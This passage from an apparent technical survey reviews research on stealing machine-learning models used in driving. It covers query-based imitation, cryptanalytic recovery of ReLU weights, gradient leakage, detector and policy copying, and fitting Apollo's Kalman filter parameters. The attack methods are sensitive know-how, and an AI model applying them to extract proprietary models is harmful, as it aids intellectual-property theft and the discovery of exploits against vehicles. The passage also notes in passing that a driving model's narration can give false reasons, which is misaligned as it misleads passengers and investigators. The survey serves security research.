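The simplest source of images to send to the target is a public collection. The target labels the images for the attacker, and they need not show anything it was built to recognise. A traffic-sign classifier will assign some sign to a holiday photograph, and its answer reveals a little about how it divides up images. But few holiday photographs resemble the borderline cases that matter on a road, such as a dirty 30 sign that might be an 80. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that copies improve considerably when the attacker's images resemble the original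 training data.

An attacker with a large pool of images can instead choose which ones to send. This is a form of active learning, a technique for reducing how much data people must label, with the target model taking the place of the human expert (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, 2023). One common rule is to pick the images about which the current copy is least certain. If the copy rates a figure as 51% cyclist and 49% motorcyclist, the target's answer will probably change the copy a lot, whereas a query about a figure it rates as 99% cyclist is more likely to be wasted. The weakness of this rule is that an early copy can be confidently wrong, and the attacker will then avoid the images that would correct it.

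An attacker with no suitable images can train a generator, a network that turns random noise into pictures. The generator and the copy train against each other. If *f* is the target, *g* the copy, *G* the generator, *z* a sample of noise and *D* a measure of disagreement, the aim is:

min over *g*, max over *G*, of the average of *D*(*f*(*G*(*z*)), *g*(*G*(*z*)))

The generator learns to make pictures on which the copy and the target disagree, and the copy learns to match the target's answers on them. The pictures may not resemble anything real. To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how a small change in a picture would affect the disagreement. They can calculate this for the copy but not for the target, so they may have to estimate it by sending the target many slightly altered pictures, which uses up queries.

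In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. Most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, and many of these used between 10,000 and 50,000. That is usually no more than one query for each image in the target's training set. Attacks with generators usually needed millions of queries, or at least 100 per training image. In 2016, the lowest price Google allowed on its service was $0.50 per thousand queries. At that rate, 50,000 queries would cost $25 and ten million $5,000, so even attacks with generators were affordable where nobody limited the number of queries.

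These counts probably understate the effort of copying a driving model. Of the 47 papers, 45 attacked classifiers of tiny images: handwritten digits, items of clothing, or thumbnails sorted into ten categories. Thirteen used German traffic signs, which are closer to driving, but each picture contains a single sign already cropped from the scene. None of the papers attacked newer architectures such as vision transformers. One attack in the review, by Milli and colleagues, copied digit classifiers by querying them with noise but failed on the thumbnails. The term "data-free", which researchers use for attacks with generators, can also mislead, because some of these generators had been trained on real photographs.

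### Finding a ReLU network's parameters from its bends

Cryptographers have worked on recovering the exact parameters of networks built from ReLUs, components that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) compares such a network to a block cipher, a standard method of encryption. Both alternate linear and non-linear steps and contain secret numbers. However, a good cipher scrambles its output when a single bit of the input changes, whereas a ReLU network's output follows a straight line under small input changes and bends only where a neuron switches on or off. The attack works by measuring those bends.

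Suppose a small steering network takes the lane offset *e* and heading error *h* from the earlier example, and has one hidden neuron:

*f*(*e*, *h*) = 2 × ReLU(3*e* − 4*h* − 1)

The attacker knows that the network has this form but not the numbers in it. The output stays at zero while 3*e* − 4*h* − 1 is negative and rises steadily once that expression becomes positive. An input at which the expression equals zero, such as *e* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, is a critical point. The attacker can find one by measuring the slope of the output at two inputs. If the slopes differ, a critical point lies between those inputs, and the attacker can locate it by repeatedly halving the interval.

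At a critical point *x*, the attacker takes a tiny step *ε* forwards and backwards in some direction Δ, and calculates the second difference:

(*f*(*x* + *ε*Δ) + *f*(*x* − *ε*Δ) − 2*f*(*x*)) / *ε*

On a straight stretch the two changes cancel and the result is zero. At the bend, it measures how sharply the slope changes:

- A step in *e* alone gives 6, which is 2 × 3.
- A step in *h* alone gives 8, which is 2 × 4.
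- A step in both together gives 2. If the two weights had the same sign it would be 14, so the signs must be opposite.

The weights on *e* and *h* are therefore in the ratio 3 to −4. With weights of 3 and −4, the constant is −1, because 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 at the critical point. The attacker cannot find the overall scale, but in a ReLU network this makes no difference to the output.

The neuron's sign is one ambiguity that does matter. Reversing all the signs gives ReLU(−3*e* + 4*h* + 1), which has a bend of the same size in the same place but switches on as the original switches off. The attacker needs a further test to tell them apart, and this problem has slowed research for years.

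A deeper network mixes bends from every layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to separate them. The attacker collects many critical points, calculates the weights that each one implies, and groups the points that agree. Points from the same first-layer neuron all imply the same weights, while points from a deeper neuron generally do not, because its effect on the output depends on which earlier neurons are active. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input and treat the second layer as the first. They repeat this for each later layer.

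### How large a network can attackers recover?

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this attack in 2020. They recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries, but their method of finding signs took exponentially longer as the number of neurons grew, and in practice they never got beyond three layers. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a much faster method for the signs and reported recovering a network with 1.2 million parameters. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that this experiment assumed the attacker already knew the size of every weight and needed only the signs, while the existing method for finding the sizes failed in deep layers.

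Liu and colleagues repaired that method and carried out a complete attack on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. Their copy came within 0.04% of the target's output on 73% of the input space. The larger of these two networks has about 25,000 parameters, nearly all in the first layer, so the advance was in the network's depth rather than its size.

They also assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. Shen and colleagues removed this assumption in September 2026. Their attack starts by guessing that a layer has one neuron, then adds one at a time, checking each guess for patterns that appear or disappear at the true width. In one test, the number used to check the guess fell by about seven orders of magnitude once the guess passed the true width. The largest network in their main results has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and about 55,000 parameters. Recovering it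 took about eight million queries and 44 minutes.

All these attacks need the network's raw numerical output. An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure a slope, but can still find the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes from, say, "cyclist" to "pedestrian". This boundary has flat parts, with a crease wherever a neuron switches, so the creases provide the same kind of information as the bends. In 2025, a team led by Carlini used these creases in an attack and argued that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

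Ito and colleagues found exceptions in the trained networks they studied, where some deep neurons were active for almost every input. A neuron that never switches leaves no crease. The attacker cannot ignore it, because it still affects later layers, and finding an input that switches it can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. Ito and colleagues instead recover such neurons indirectly, by measuring their combined effect on the next layer. The copy then behaves like the target as long as those neurons stay active.

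The same team later completed a label-only attack without any inside access. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) copied trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with their targets on over 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs. Random noise is a sensible way to test equivalence across the whole input space, but it does not directly measure agreement on real pictures.

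Vision systems mostly use convolutional layers, which slide the same small set of weights across an image. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a digit-recognition network from the 1990s, using only its output labels. The attack took 12.65 hours and about 2.1 billion queries to recover about 2,600 parameters. An earlier attack that used raw outputs needed about 164 million queries for the same layers. Sending 2.1 billion queries through a camera at ten frames a second would take more than six years.

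Size is not the only obstacle to copying driving networks this way. Measuring a bend requires tiny steps in the input and very exact answers, so these attacks typically assume 64-bit arithmetic. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules them out for the convolutional networks it studies, which are larger and use 16-bit numbers. Engineers often choose low precision for networks in vehicles too, because it saves time and power. Many recent language models have also replaced ReLUs with gated units, which multiply two signals and usually produce smooth curves instead of sharp bends. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) extends parameter recovery to these units, but only for blocks outside a complete model.

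*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) combines recovery with imitation. It first recovers the directions of a network's weights, then uses predicted labels to rebuild the rest. The experiments give the attacker access to gradients, hidden activations and the target's parameters, so they do not show that an outsider could do the same. With that access, the attack recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of the largest network when it used leaky ReLUs, which let a fraction of each negative number through, and none when it used ordinary ReLUs. For a car's detector or policy, then, outsiders who see only answers still have to rely on imitation. The exact methods are a more realistic threat to small components, such as a short steering rule or a filter with a few hand-tuned values.

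### Why explanations give away more than answers

Some services return an explanation with each answer. A common type is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Many of these maps are computed from gradients, which measure how much a slight change in each input would change the output.

The gradient of the steering rule is its pair of weights, 3 and 0.8. An attacker who receives the gradient along with an answer can read off both weights and then calculate the constant, so one query is enough instead of three. For a linear rule with *d* inputs, one answer with its gradient replaces *d* + 1 answers without it.

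A deep network has no single gradient, but the gradient at each input still describes the network's behaviour close by. Estimating it from plain answers takes roughly one extra query for every pixel, which is 784 for the small digit images in many of these experiments. The attacker can also use gradients in training, by penalising the copy when its slopes differ from the target's as well as when its answers do:

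*L* = (*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))² + *λ* × |∇*g*(*x*) − ∇*f*(*x*)|²

Here ∇ is the gradient, and *λ* sets how much the slopes count. A copy that matches both the answers and the slopes is more likely to be right about nearby inputs that the attacker never sent.

How much an explanation leaks depends on its form. A raw gradient gives a signed number for each pixel. The coloured overlays that people usually see are coarser and may show only which region mattered most. The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues cites experiments in which explanations produced better copies than probabilities did, but few researchers have studied this. None of the 47 papers combined explanations with public images from outside the target's data, the kind of images a real attacker would probably have.

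Some driving models, such as Alpamayo, give a different kind of explanation by describing their reasoning in words. Alpamayo is openly available, so nobody needs to steal it, but a company could build a closed model that also describes its reasoning. Without that description, a passenger on the wet street with the billboard would feel only the car's movements. If the screen reads "slow down, a lorry may pull out", the passenger learns that the model has mistaken a picture for a vehicle. That sentence could replace many test drives for someone looking for errors to exploit.

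A rival could also train a copy on the text. The sentence is a ready-made label for a step between the camera image and the path, and the copy can learn to predict its words along with the car's movements. Training might then take fewer drives, because the copy would not have to infer from the path alone which object mattered.

However, a sentence of the model's narration reveals much less about its parameters than a gradient does. The narration may also be false, since a model can write a plausible reason that had little influence on its path. A copy trained on such narration could learn to give the same reasons without learning to drive the same way. To find out how much narration helps, researchers could train two copies on the same recorded drives, one with the narration and one without.

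The text also reveals information only to people who can read it. An owner can keep it inside the computer, or show passengers a short message such as "slowing for traffic". But passengers may trust a car more if they see an explanation of its driving, and crash investigators will want the full text, so the owner has to decide how much of it each group can see.

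## Do these attacks work on object detectors and driving policies?

Researchers have copied object detectors trained on street scenes, and in the best-documented experiments the copies kept roughly 70% to 85% of the target's accuracy. They have also copied policies, but only small ones for a simple video game and for simulated tasks such as balancing a pole, walking or moving a robot arm. Nobody appears to have published a copy of a network that drives a commercial car.

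### When the answer is a list of boxes

A classifier gives one set of class probabilities per image, so an attacker can compare the target's with the copy's, class by class. A detector returns a list of objects whose length depends on the scene. For the wet street, the target's list might contain a cyclist, two parked cars and the lorry that is only a picture, each with a class, a confidence score and a box's position and size. The copy may return three boxes or six. The attacker has to decide which of the copy's boxes correspond to which of the target's before measuring any difference.

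The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't overlap score 0. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

The target also hides most of its working. Many detectors first propose a large number of overlapping boxes. A clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, then keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster and deletes its near-duplicates, and the attacker sees only what is left. For this reason, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MEAOD*, give up on comparing the two models' raw outputs. They train the copy with the ordinary loss for its own architecture, as though human annotators had drawn the target's boxes. In simplified form, this loss is:

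*L* = *L*(box) + *L*(object) + *L*(class)

The terms penalise a badly placed box, a wrong judgement about whether an object is present, and a wrong label. The second term trains the copy to repeat the target's mistakes. Anywhere without a box counts as background, so if the target misses a pedestrian, the copy learns to ignore that pedestrian.

Detectors also limit the attacker's choice of images. A classifier has to give every image some label, but a detector shown something unfamiliar usually returns an empty list, which gives the copy very little to learn from. The attacker therefore needs pictures of the right kind of scene. *Imitated Detectors* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a few real samples and uses a text-to-image model to generate more objects. Li and colleagues object that its pictures lack backgrounds and that some objects are of poor quality, although they did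 not test the attack directly because its code was not public.

### Copying four detectors with 10,000 queries

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who has plenty of unlabelled road images, knows which categories the target recognises, and receives boxes, classes and scores from a cloud service. Their targets were three versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, and the older Fast R-CNN. They trained each target twice, once on driving pictures from nuImages, which they sorted into ten categories, and once on 20 categories of everyday objects from COCO. The attacker used different public collections, BDD100K for driving and VOC for everyday objects. Each attack used 10,000 queries and had three parts.

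1. The attacker picked about 6,000 images from the pool, in rounds, choosing those about which the current copy was least certain.
2. The attacker counted the objects found so far, searched the internet for pictures of the rare categories, such as traffic cones, and sent about 4,000 of these.
3. The attacker cleaned the target's answers by discarding low-confidence boxes and adding objects that the copy itself found at several image sizes.

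The uncertainty score in the first step has to cover both what an object is and where it is. For each object, Li and colleagues multiply two quantities:

*U*(class) = *C* × (1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂))²

*U*(place) = the sum of (1 − IoU) over the copy's competing boxes

Here *C* is the copy's confidence that an object is present, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are its two highest class probabilities. Suppose *C* is 0.9 and the copy gives a figure a 50% probability of being a cyclist and 40% of being a pedestrian. The class score is 0.73. If two competing boxes have IoUs of 0.8 and 0.6 with the strongest one, the place score is 0.6, and the product is 0.44. If the class probabilities were 95% and 3% instead, the product would be about 0.003. An image's score is the sum over its objects, which probably favours images of crowded streets.

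The table gives the results on driving images, with accuracy measured as mean average precision (mAP). mAP runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. Here, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Target | Target's mAP | Copy | Copy's mAP | Share of target's mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.719 | YOLOv5 (architecture known) | 0.579 | 80.5% |
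| YOLOv7 | 0.794 | YOLOv7 (architecture known) | 0.554 | 69.7% |
| YOLOv7 | 0.794 | YOLOv5 | 0.576 | 72.5% |
| YOLOv3 | 0.742 | YOLOv5 | 0.552 | 74.4% |
| Fast R-CNN | 0.615 | YOLOv5 | 0.523 | 85.0% |
| YOLOv5 | 0.719 | YOLOv7 | 0.543 | 75.5% |

Li and colleagues say their attack extracts over 70% of the target's performance. That is about right for driving images, but on everyday objects four of the six copies reached only 65% to 68%. The percentages also make attacks on weak targets look more successful. The copy of Fast R-CNN, for example, has the lowest accuracy in the table but the highest percentage of its target's performance.

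Knowing the architecture made little difference. The copy of YOLOv7 was slightly better when the attacker built it with YOLOv5 than with YOLOv7 itself. The choice of images mattered more. With YOLOv5 as both target and copy, 10,000 images picked at random from the driving pool gave 70.2%. Choosing uncertain images raised this to 73.6%, adding internet pictures of rare objects raised it to 79.8%, and cleaning the answers raised it to 80.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the attacker's ability to gather good query data. Their evidence supports this for an attacker who already has a large pool of street scenes, since they did not try an unsuitable pool. Sending more queries, up to 25,000, also helped, but the improvement levelled off at about 86%.

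It is harder to tell how much of this accuracy came from the target, because BDD100K comes with human-drawn labels, and a rival could train a detector on those without querying the target. Li and colleagues compare their attack with two other ways of choosing queries, but not with such a detector. If that detector reached 60% of the target's accuracy on the same test, the theft would have contributed only the last 20 percentage points.

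On two graphics cards, training the target models on nuImages took 81 to 127 hours, and training a copy took about 28. The attacker had to collect more images than the owner (93,690 against 60,655) but did not need anyone to label them.

All these figures measure accuracy extraction, not whether a copy repeats the target's errors. The cleaning step tends to remove those errors. If the target gave the billboard lorry a low score, for example, the attacker would delete it before training. An attacker who wants fidelity would have to skip the cleaning and measure how often the two models make the same mistakes.

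The same procedure should also work on lidar detectors, which return three-dimensional boxes, but the attacker would need laser scans instead of photographs, and search engines don't supply those. Rivals may have less reason to copy trajectory predictors, because they can collect the labels themselves by recording where a cyclist goes over the next few seconds.

### Copying a policy by imitation

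Detectors treat each image separately, but a driving policy's actions affect its next inputs, so an attacker who wants to copy a policy has to reproduce a sequence of decisions. Robotics researchers already had methods for this, called imitation learning, in which a model learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. This is model extraction when the expert is somebody else's policy and its owner has not agreed.

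Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, tried this on CartPole, a simulated exercise in which a policy keeps a pole upright by pushing its cart left or right. They recorded between 1,000 and 5,000 steps from each of three policies and trained imitators on them. The imitators had not yet mastered the task, but they were already useful for finding attacks on the originals. Behzadan and Hsu searched for small changes to the input that altered an imitator's action, then tried the same changes on the original. For one target, an imitator trained on 5,000 steps yielded about 175 successful changes in an episode of 500 steps, while one trained on 1,000 steps yielded about three. Unlike a stranger watching a car, their attacker also had a replica of the target's environment and saw its reward, the score that measured how well it was doing during training.

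In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020), Chen, Guo and colleagues present what they describe as the first extraction attack on policies trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Their attacker can run the target in its normal environment and see each situation and action, but not the probabilities behind the action. The attacker first works out which training algorithm produced the target. For this step, Chen and colleagues trained 250 policies for each task, using five algorithms, and taught a classifier to recognise the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions. On CartPole, the classifier was right 82% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing.

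The attacker then trains a copy with that algorithm, using generative adversarial imitation learning. As the copy acts in the environment, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish its behaviour from the target's, and the copy learns to make the two harder to distinguish. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the copy failed to match the target's reward in the first round of training but matched it fully in the second. When they used the wrong algorithm for another target, the copy never matched the target's reward.

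To test fidelity, the researchers gave the copy and the target the same situations, sampled 100 actions from each, and compared how often each action occurred. For one of the two algorithms tested, the difference was below a small threshold in 97% of situations. They also trained a policy from scratch with the same algorithm, and its behaviour differed much more from the target's. This control, which the detector experiments lack, shows that the similarity came from copying rather than from the task having only one good solution. The copies did not inherit watermarks planted in the targets.

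However, Chen and colleagues note that the imitation takes about as much effort as training a new policy, and the attacker also has to train the 250 comparison policies once. The attack saves no effort on a task like CartPole, where anyone can train a good policy, but it does give the attacker a way to predict how one particular policy will behave. CartPole is also the only task on which Chen and colleagues measured how closely the copies match their targets. They copied policies that play the video game Pong as well, and used the copies to find altered inputs that mislead the originals. Neither CartPole nor Pong is much like driving in traffic.

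### How small errors grow

A copied policy can agree with its target in almost every situation and still drive badly. Suppose the target always keeps to the middle of its lane. Recordings of it then contain no examples of a car with two wheels over the line. If the copy steers slightly wrong and drifts across, it has no example of how to return, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too. Researchers call this compounding error.

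Let ε be the probability that the copy makes a mistake at any one step while it is still on the target's usual path, and let *T* be the number of steps in a trip. If ε = 0.0001 and the copy makes ten decisions a second, it makes about one mistake every 17 minutes. A trip of *T* = 1,000 steps lasts 100 seconds.

In the worst case, the first mistake takes the copy somewhere unfamiliar and every later action is wrong too. A mistake at the first step then spoils all *T* steps, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most:

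ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

This comes to an average of about 50 wrong steps per trip. Researchers usually ignore the factor of one half and say the number of wrong steps is on the order of ε*T*², which is 100 here. About nine trips in ten go perfectly, and one goes wrong, typically around halfway.

The remedy is to let the copy drive and ask the expert what it would have done in the situations the copy gets into. The attacker adds these answers to the training data, retrains the copy and repeats the process. The best-known version of this method is called DAgger. If ε is now the error rate in the situations that the copy itself reaches, and it can recover from a mistake at once, the expected number of wrong steps is:

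ε*T* = 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1

That is one wrong step in ten trips. If each recovery takes five steps, the figure is 0.5, still far below 50. The gap widens on longer trips, because doubling *T* doubles this figure but quadruples the worst case for plain imitation.

Real driving probably falls somewhere in between, since a small steering error on a wide, straight road often corrects itself. But the calculation shows why an attacker's access matters so much. A cloud customer, or an owner who can feed data into the car's computer, can give the target model a scene in which the car has two wheels over the line and record its output, whereas a passenger can't put a robotaxi into that position. Chen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training their copy in the environment, so its training includes the results of its own mistakes. Doing the same for a car would require a good simulator.

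### Copying a controller without its environment

An attacker might be able to reach a policy over a network but not run the machine it controls. *Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) presents the first attack for this situation. The attacker can send the policy any numbers and read the action it returns, but doesn't know what the numbers mean or what range they normally take. The range is easy to guess for images, because pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. A controller's inputs might instead be a speed, an angle and a temperature, and most random combinations of these would never occur in practice.

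*AI Model Stealing under Realistic Threat Models* (Zhuang, 2025), a doctoral thesis written at the car-parts supplier Bosch, explains the attack in detail. The attack relies on a guess that a policy behaves more simply on inputs far from its training data than on familiar ones. If so, inputs on which the policy is hard to imitate are likely to be close to its training data.

1. The attacker draws inputs from a bell curve, initially with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every input, and records the target's actions.
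2. The attacker trains a copy on these pairs.
3. A discriminator learns to tell the target's actions from the copy's, and gives each input a weight *r* that is high where the two are easy to tell apart.
4. The attacker moves the bell curve towards the inputs with high weights and starts again.

The new mean is the sum of *r* × *s* divided by the sum of *r*, where *s* is an input and *r* is its weight. If the attacker has tried speeds of 0, 10 and 20 metres per second, with weights of 1, 2 and 5, the mean moves from 10 to (0 + 20 + 100) / 8, or 15. The attacker updates the spread in a similar way. After using most of the query budget, the attacker trains a final copy on the bell curve that proved hardest to imitate.

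Zhuang tested the guess on 600 bell curves and found a strong correlation: the closer a curve was to the target's real inputs, the harder the target was to imitate. The attack worked well on some simulated robots and poorly on others. The percentages below compare the copy's reward with the target's.

| Simulated task | Queries | Copy's reward as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 5 million | 97% |
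| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 50 million | 101% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 50 million | 47% |
| Robot arm, reaching for a point | 10 million | about 100% |
| Robot arm, picking up and placing an object | 10 million | about 70% |
| Robot arm, sliding an object to a target | not stated for the final figure | about 21% |

For the robot arms, the attacker started with a bell curve that had the correct spread but the wrong mean. Zhuang did this because the default starting point was already nearly right, which left little to improve. Those results therefore depend on information that an outsider would not have.

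The attack failed on the sliding task even though the attacker estimated the range of inputs well. The arm's important actions come at the start, and it then waits for the object to arrive, so in most of the recorded actions it does very little. Driving has a similar imbalance. Hours of motorway driving contain very few of the decisions a rival would most like to copy, so a copied model could match nearly all of the recorded actions without having learned those decisions.

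Zhuang also found that the copies' rewards varied more when their architecture differed from the target's, and attributed this to compounding error. At ten queries a second, five million queries take about six days and fifty million take nearly two months, which is feasible for someone with a car's computer on a workbench. But the targets were small networks that take a short list of numbers as input. Zhuang left out policies that take images, because their input range is usually known, so the experiments give little evidence about whether the attack works on a network that drives from cameras.

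### Learning by watching other vehicles

A rival who cannot query a robotaxi can still follow it and watch how it drives. *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) studies an attacker who can watch a controller but cannot choose its inputs, and who has an imperfect version of the objective it was trained to maximise. The attacker first searches for every set of parameters at which training could have stopped, without observing the target, and then discards those whose actions disagree with the target's.

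For a controller that balances a pendulum, the search produced 2,047 candidates. Watching the controller for 150 steps left between 1 and 13 of them, about four on average over 25 runs. For a controller that drives a toy car out of a valley, watching reduced 9,136 candidates to about six on average. In one of the toy-car runs, a surviving candidate matched the target throughout the observed drive but differed from it by more than the permitted error elsewhere. An attacker who only watches cannot test situations that did not come up, which is the basic weakness of this approach. The method also samples possible parameters on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so it cannot work on a network with millions of them.

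In 2022, Dian Chen and Philipp Krähenbühl trained a driving policy in simulation on the movements of their own car and all the vehicles it could detect, without trying to copy any particular vehicle. They had no sensor data from the other vehicles, so they trained their system to describe a scene in a form that does not depend on which vehicle is observing it. The system could then learn from another vehicle's path as though it had been driving that vehicle.

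A company with its own test fleet could do something similar with recordings of a rival's robotaxis. Its cars already measure the position and speed of everything around them, and its engineers could pick out the drives of one make of robotaxi. The recordings would show the robotaxis' paths but not their steering and braking commands. The engineers would also have to guess what each robotaxi saw from its own position, where it was going, and whether it pulled over for a passenger or a hazard.

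Chen and Krähenbühl could mix drivers because they wanted a policy that drives well. Someone who wants to reproduce one robotaxi's habits needs many examples of that robotaxi in comparable situations. Even then, simple imitation can fail if the robotaxi behaves differently from one occasion to the next. If it passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a copy trained to minimise the average squared error will steer down the middle, towards the obstacle. In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020) try to exploit this kind of weakness by training a set of near-optimal policies whose combined demonstrations are useless to an observer. They call the problem one of "policy privacy", and say that others can clone human drivers' behaviour, as well as robots', without consent.

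### Production driving networks

A brief search of preprints in December 2026 found no report of anyone extracting a production end-to-end driving network. This is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a company that had copied a competitor's network would be unlikely to publish the result.

Each published experiment leaves out part of the problem. Detector attacks use real street scenes but treat each picture separately. Policy attacks deal with sequences, but the models they target take only a few numbers as input or play simple games. A network like Tesla's processes video from several cameras and controls the car continuously, so an attacker would need suitable footage and a way to correct the copy when it strays.

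Imitation works on driving models of this size when the owner does it. Waymo distils its student models this way, with full access to the teacher models and its own recordings. An outsider would have fewer and less detailed outputs to train on, and no published experiment has measured how much worse the resulting copy would drive.

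## Can secret parameters be recovered from a car on the road?

An attacker can closely estimate a small model's parameters if they know its form and can read its inputs and outputs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Play the Imitation Game*, tested this on the Kalman filter, the software that works out where a car is. Their attack, TaskMaster, recovered the parameters of a filter they built themselves to within about 1%. It was less accurate against the secret filter in Baidu's Apollo. Even with access inside the car, it produced copies whose estimates differed from the original's by 0.37 to 1.26 metres. A simulated attacker in a following car did worse.

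### What the filter's settings do

A Kalman filter predicts where the car should be, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. On a straight road, where one number *x* gives the position, a cycle looks like this:

Prediction: *x*⁻ = *x* + *u* and *P*⁻ = *P* + *Q*

Correction: *K* = *P*⁻ / (*P*⁻ + *R*), then *x* = *x*⁻ + *K*(*z* − *x*⁻) and *P* = (1 − *K*)*P*⁻

Here *u* is the distance moved according to the motion sensors, *z* is a position measured by GPS or lidar, and *P* is the uncertainty of the filter's estimate. *Q* is the uncertainty that each prediction adds, and *R* is the uncertainty of the measurement. *P*, *Q* and *R* determine the gain, *K*, which is the share of the difference between the predicted and measured positions that the filter corrects.

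Suppose the filter predicts 100 metres, GPS gives 102, and *P*⁻ is 1. With *R* set to 3, the gain is 0.25 and the new estimate is 100.5 metres. With *R* set to 1, the gain is 0.5 and the estimate is 101 metres. If *R* is too low, the estimate follows the noise in the GPS signal, and if it is too high, the estimate drifts with the errors of the car's motion sensors.

Apollo's version tracks 16 quantities, including velocity, orientation and the slow drift of the motion sensors, so *Q* and *R* become matrices (tables of numbers). The equations are in textbooks, so the main secret is the values in these matrices. Baidu publishes most of Apollo's source code but supplies the filter only as a compiled program. One of its designers told Zhang and colleagues that a specialised team had needed more than six months to tune it, and that Baidu's leadership had decided to keep it closed.

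Zhang and colleagues compare Apollo's error of 0.054 metres with 1.17 and 1.91 metres for two academic filters to show how much tuning matters, but the figures come from different tests. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion*, by Apollo's designers Wan, Yang and colleagues (2017), reports Apollo's error over 48.1 km of ordinary roads. The other two figures come from *Drift with Devil*, a study of attacks with false GPS signals by Shen, Won and colleagues (2020). Shen and colleagues tuned both filters themselves, one designed for general robotics and one for drones, and tested them on a single recording of about four minutes. They attribute Apollo's lead partly to better tuning and partly to extra design features, which a thief would not get by copying *Q* and *R*.

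### Three places to observe from

Zhang and colleagues consider three attackers:

- One buys, rents or borrows the car and taps the connections between its computers. This attacker sees what enters the filter and the estimates that leave it.
- Another plugs a reader into the car, or brings portable sensors, and records the sensor readings and the commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The filter's own estimates stay hidden.
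- The last follows in another car and has to infer both the target's sensor readings and its commands from outside.

Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on recorded data, without tapping or following a car. They used five public recordings from KAIST Complex Urban, a set of sensor data that a mapping vehicle had collected in several cities. They ran the recordings through two target filters and saved the results. They had built one filter themselves to a design published by Joan Solà, so they knew its parameters. The other was the compiled filter from Apollo 2.5, so they could compare only its behaviour with the copy's. They fitted each copy to 1,000 consecutive readings from one recording and tested it on the other four.

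### Cutting 252 unknowns to 13

The fitting works much like training a neural network, because every step in a Kalman filter is a formula whose slope can be calculated.

1. The attacker guesses values for *Q* and *R* and runs the copy on the recorded sensor readings.
2. The attacker compares the copy's estimates, *x*ᵢ, with the target's, *x′*ᵢ, using the loss *L* = log((1/*N*) Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ|²), where *N* is the number of estimates.
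3. The attacker calculates how a small change in each value would alter the loss, then adjusts *Q* while holding *R* fixed, and *R* while holding *Q* fixed.
4. The attacker repeats this for up to 200 passes through the data.

Adjusting the two separately allows a different step size for each. This helps because the motion sensors, whose readings are used to make the predictions, produce data about 50 times as often as GPS.

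*Q* is a 15-by-15 matrix, so it holds 225 numbers. Following Solà's design, Zhang and colleagues assumed that four values determine all of them: one each for velocity, orientation, accelerometer drift and gyroscope drift. The three *R* matrices, for GPS position, lidar position and lidar heading, hold nine numbers each. They reduced these 27 numbers to 9 by assuming that errors in different directions are unrelated. In a test, a version with 45 unknowns in *Q* needed twice as many passes to reach a similar loss, and each pass took twice as long.

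These assumptions suit a target built to Solà's design, but they fit Apollo less well. Wan and colleagues calculate a new *R* for every GPS measurement and every horizontal lidar position, and keep fixed values only for lidar height and heading. Their lidar calculation also allows errors in two directions to be correlated. Much of Apollo's *R* is therefore calculated rather than stored. The experiments may have avoided some of this difficulty. Shen and colleagues, who used the same recordings, had no detailed map for Apollo's lidar system, so in place of its output they used the vehicle's true positions with a fixed uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues probably did something similar, which an attacker on the road couldn't do.

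An attacker who sees only sensor readings and commands must also imitate the controller, which turns the filter's estimates into commands. Apollo's steering controller solves an equation by repeated approximation, which makes slopes hard to calculate. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a simpler controller from the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, and fitted the filter and controller jointly.

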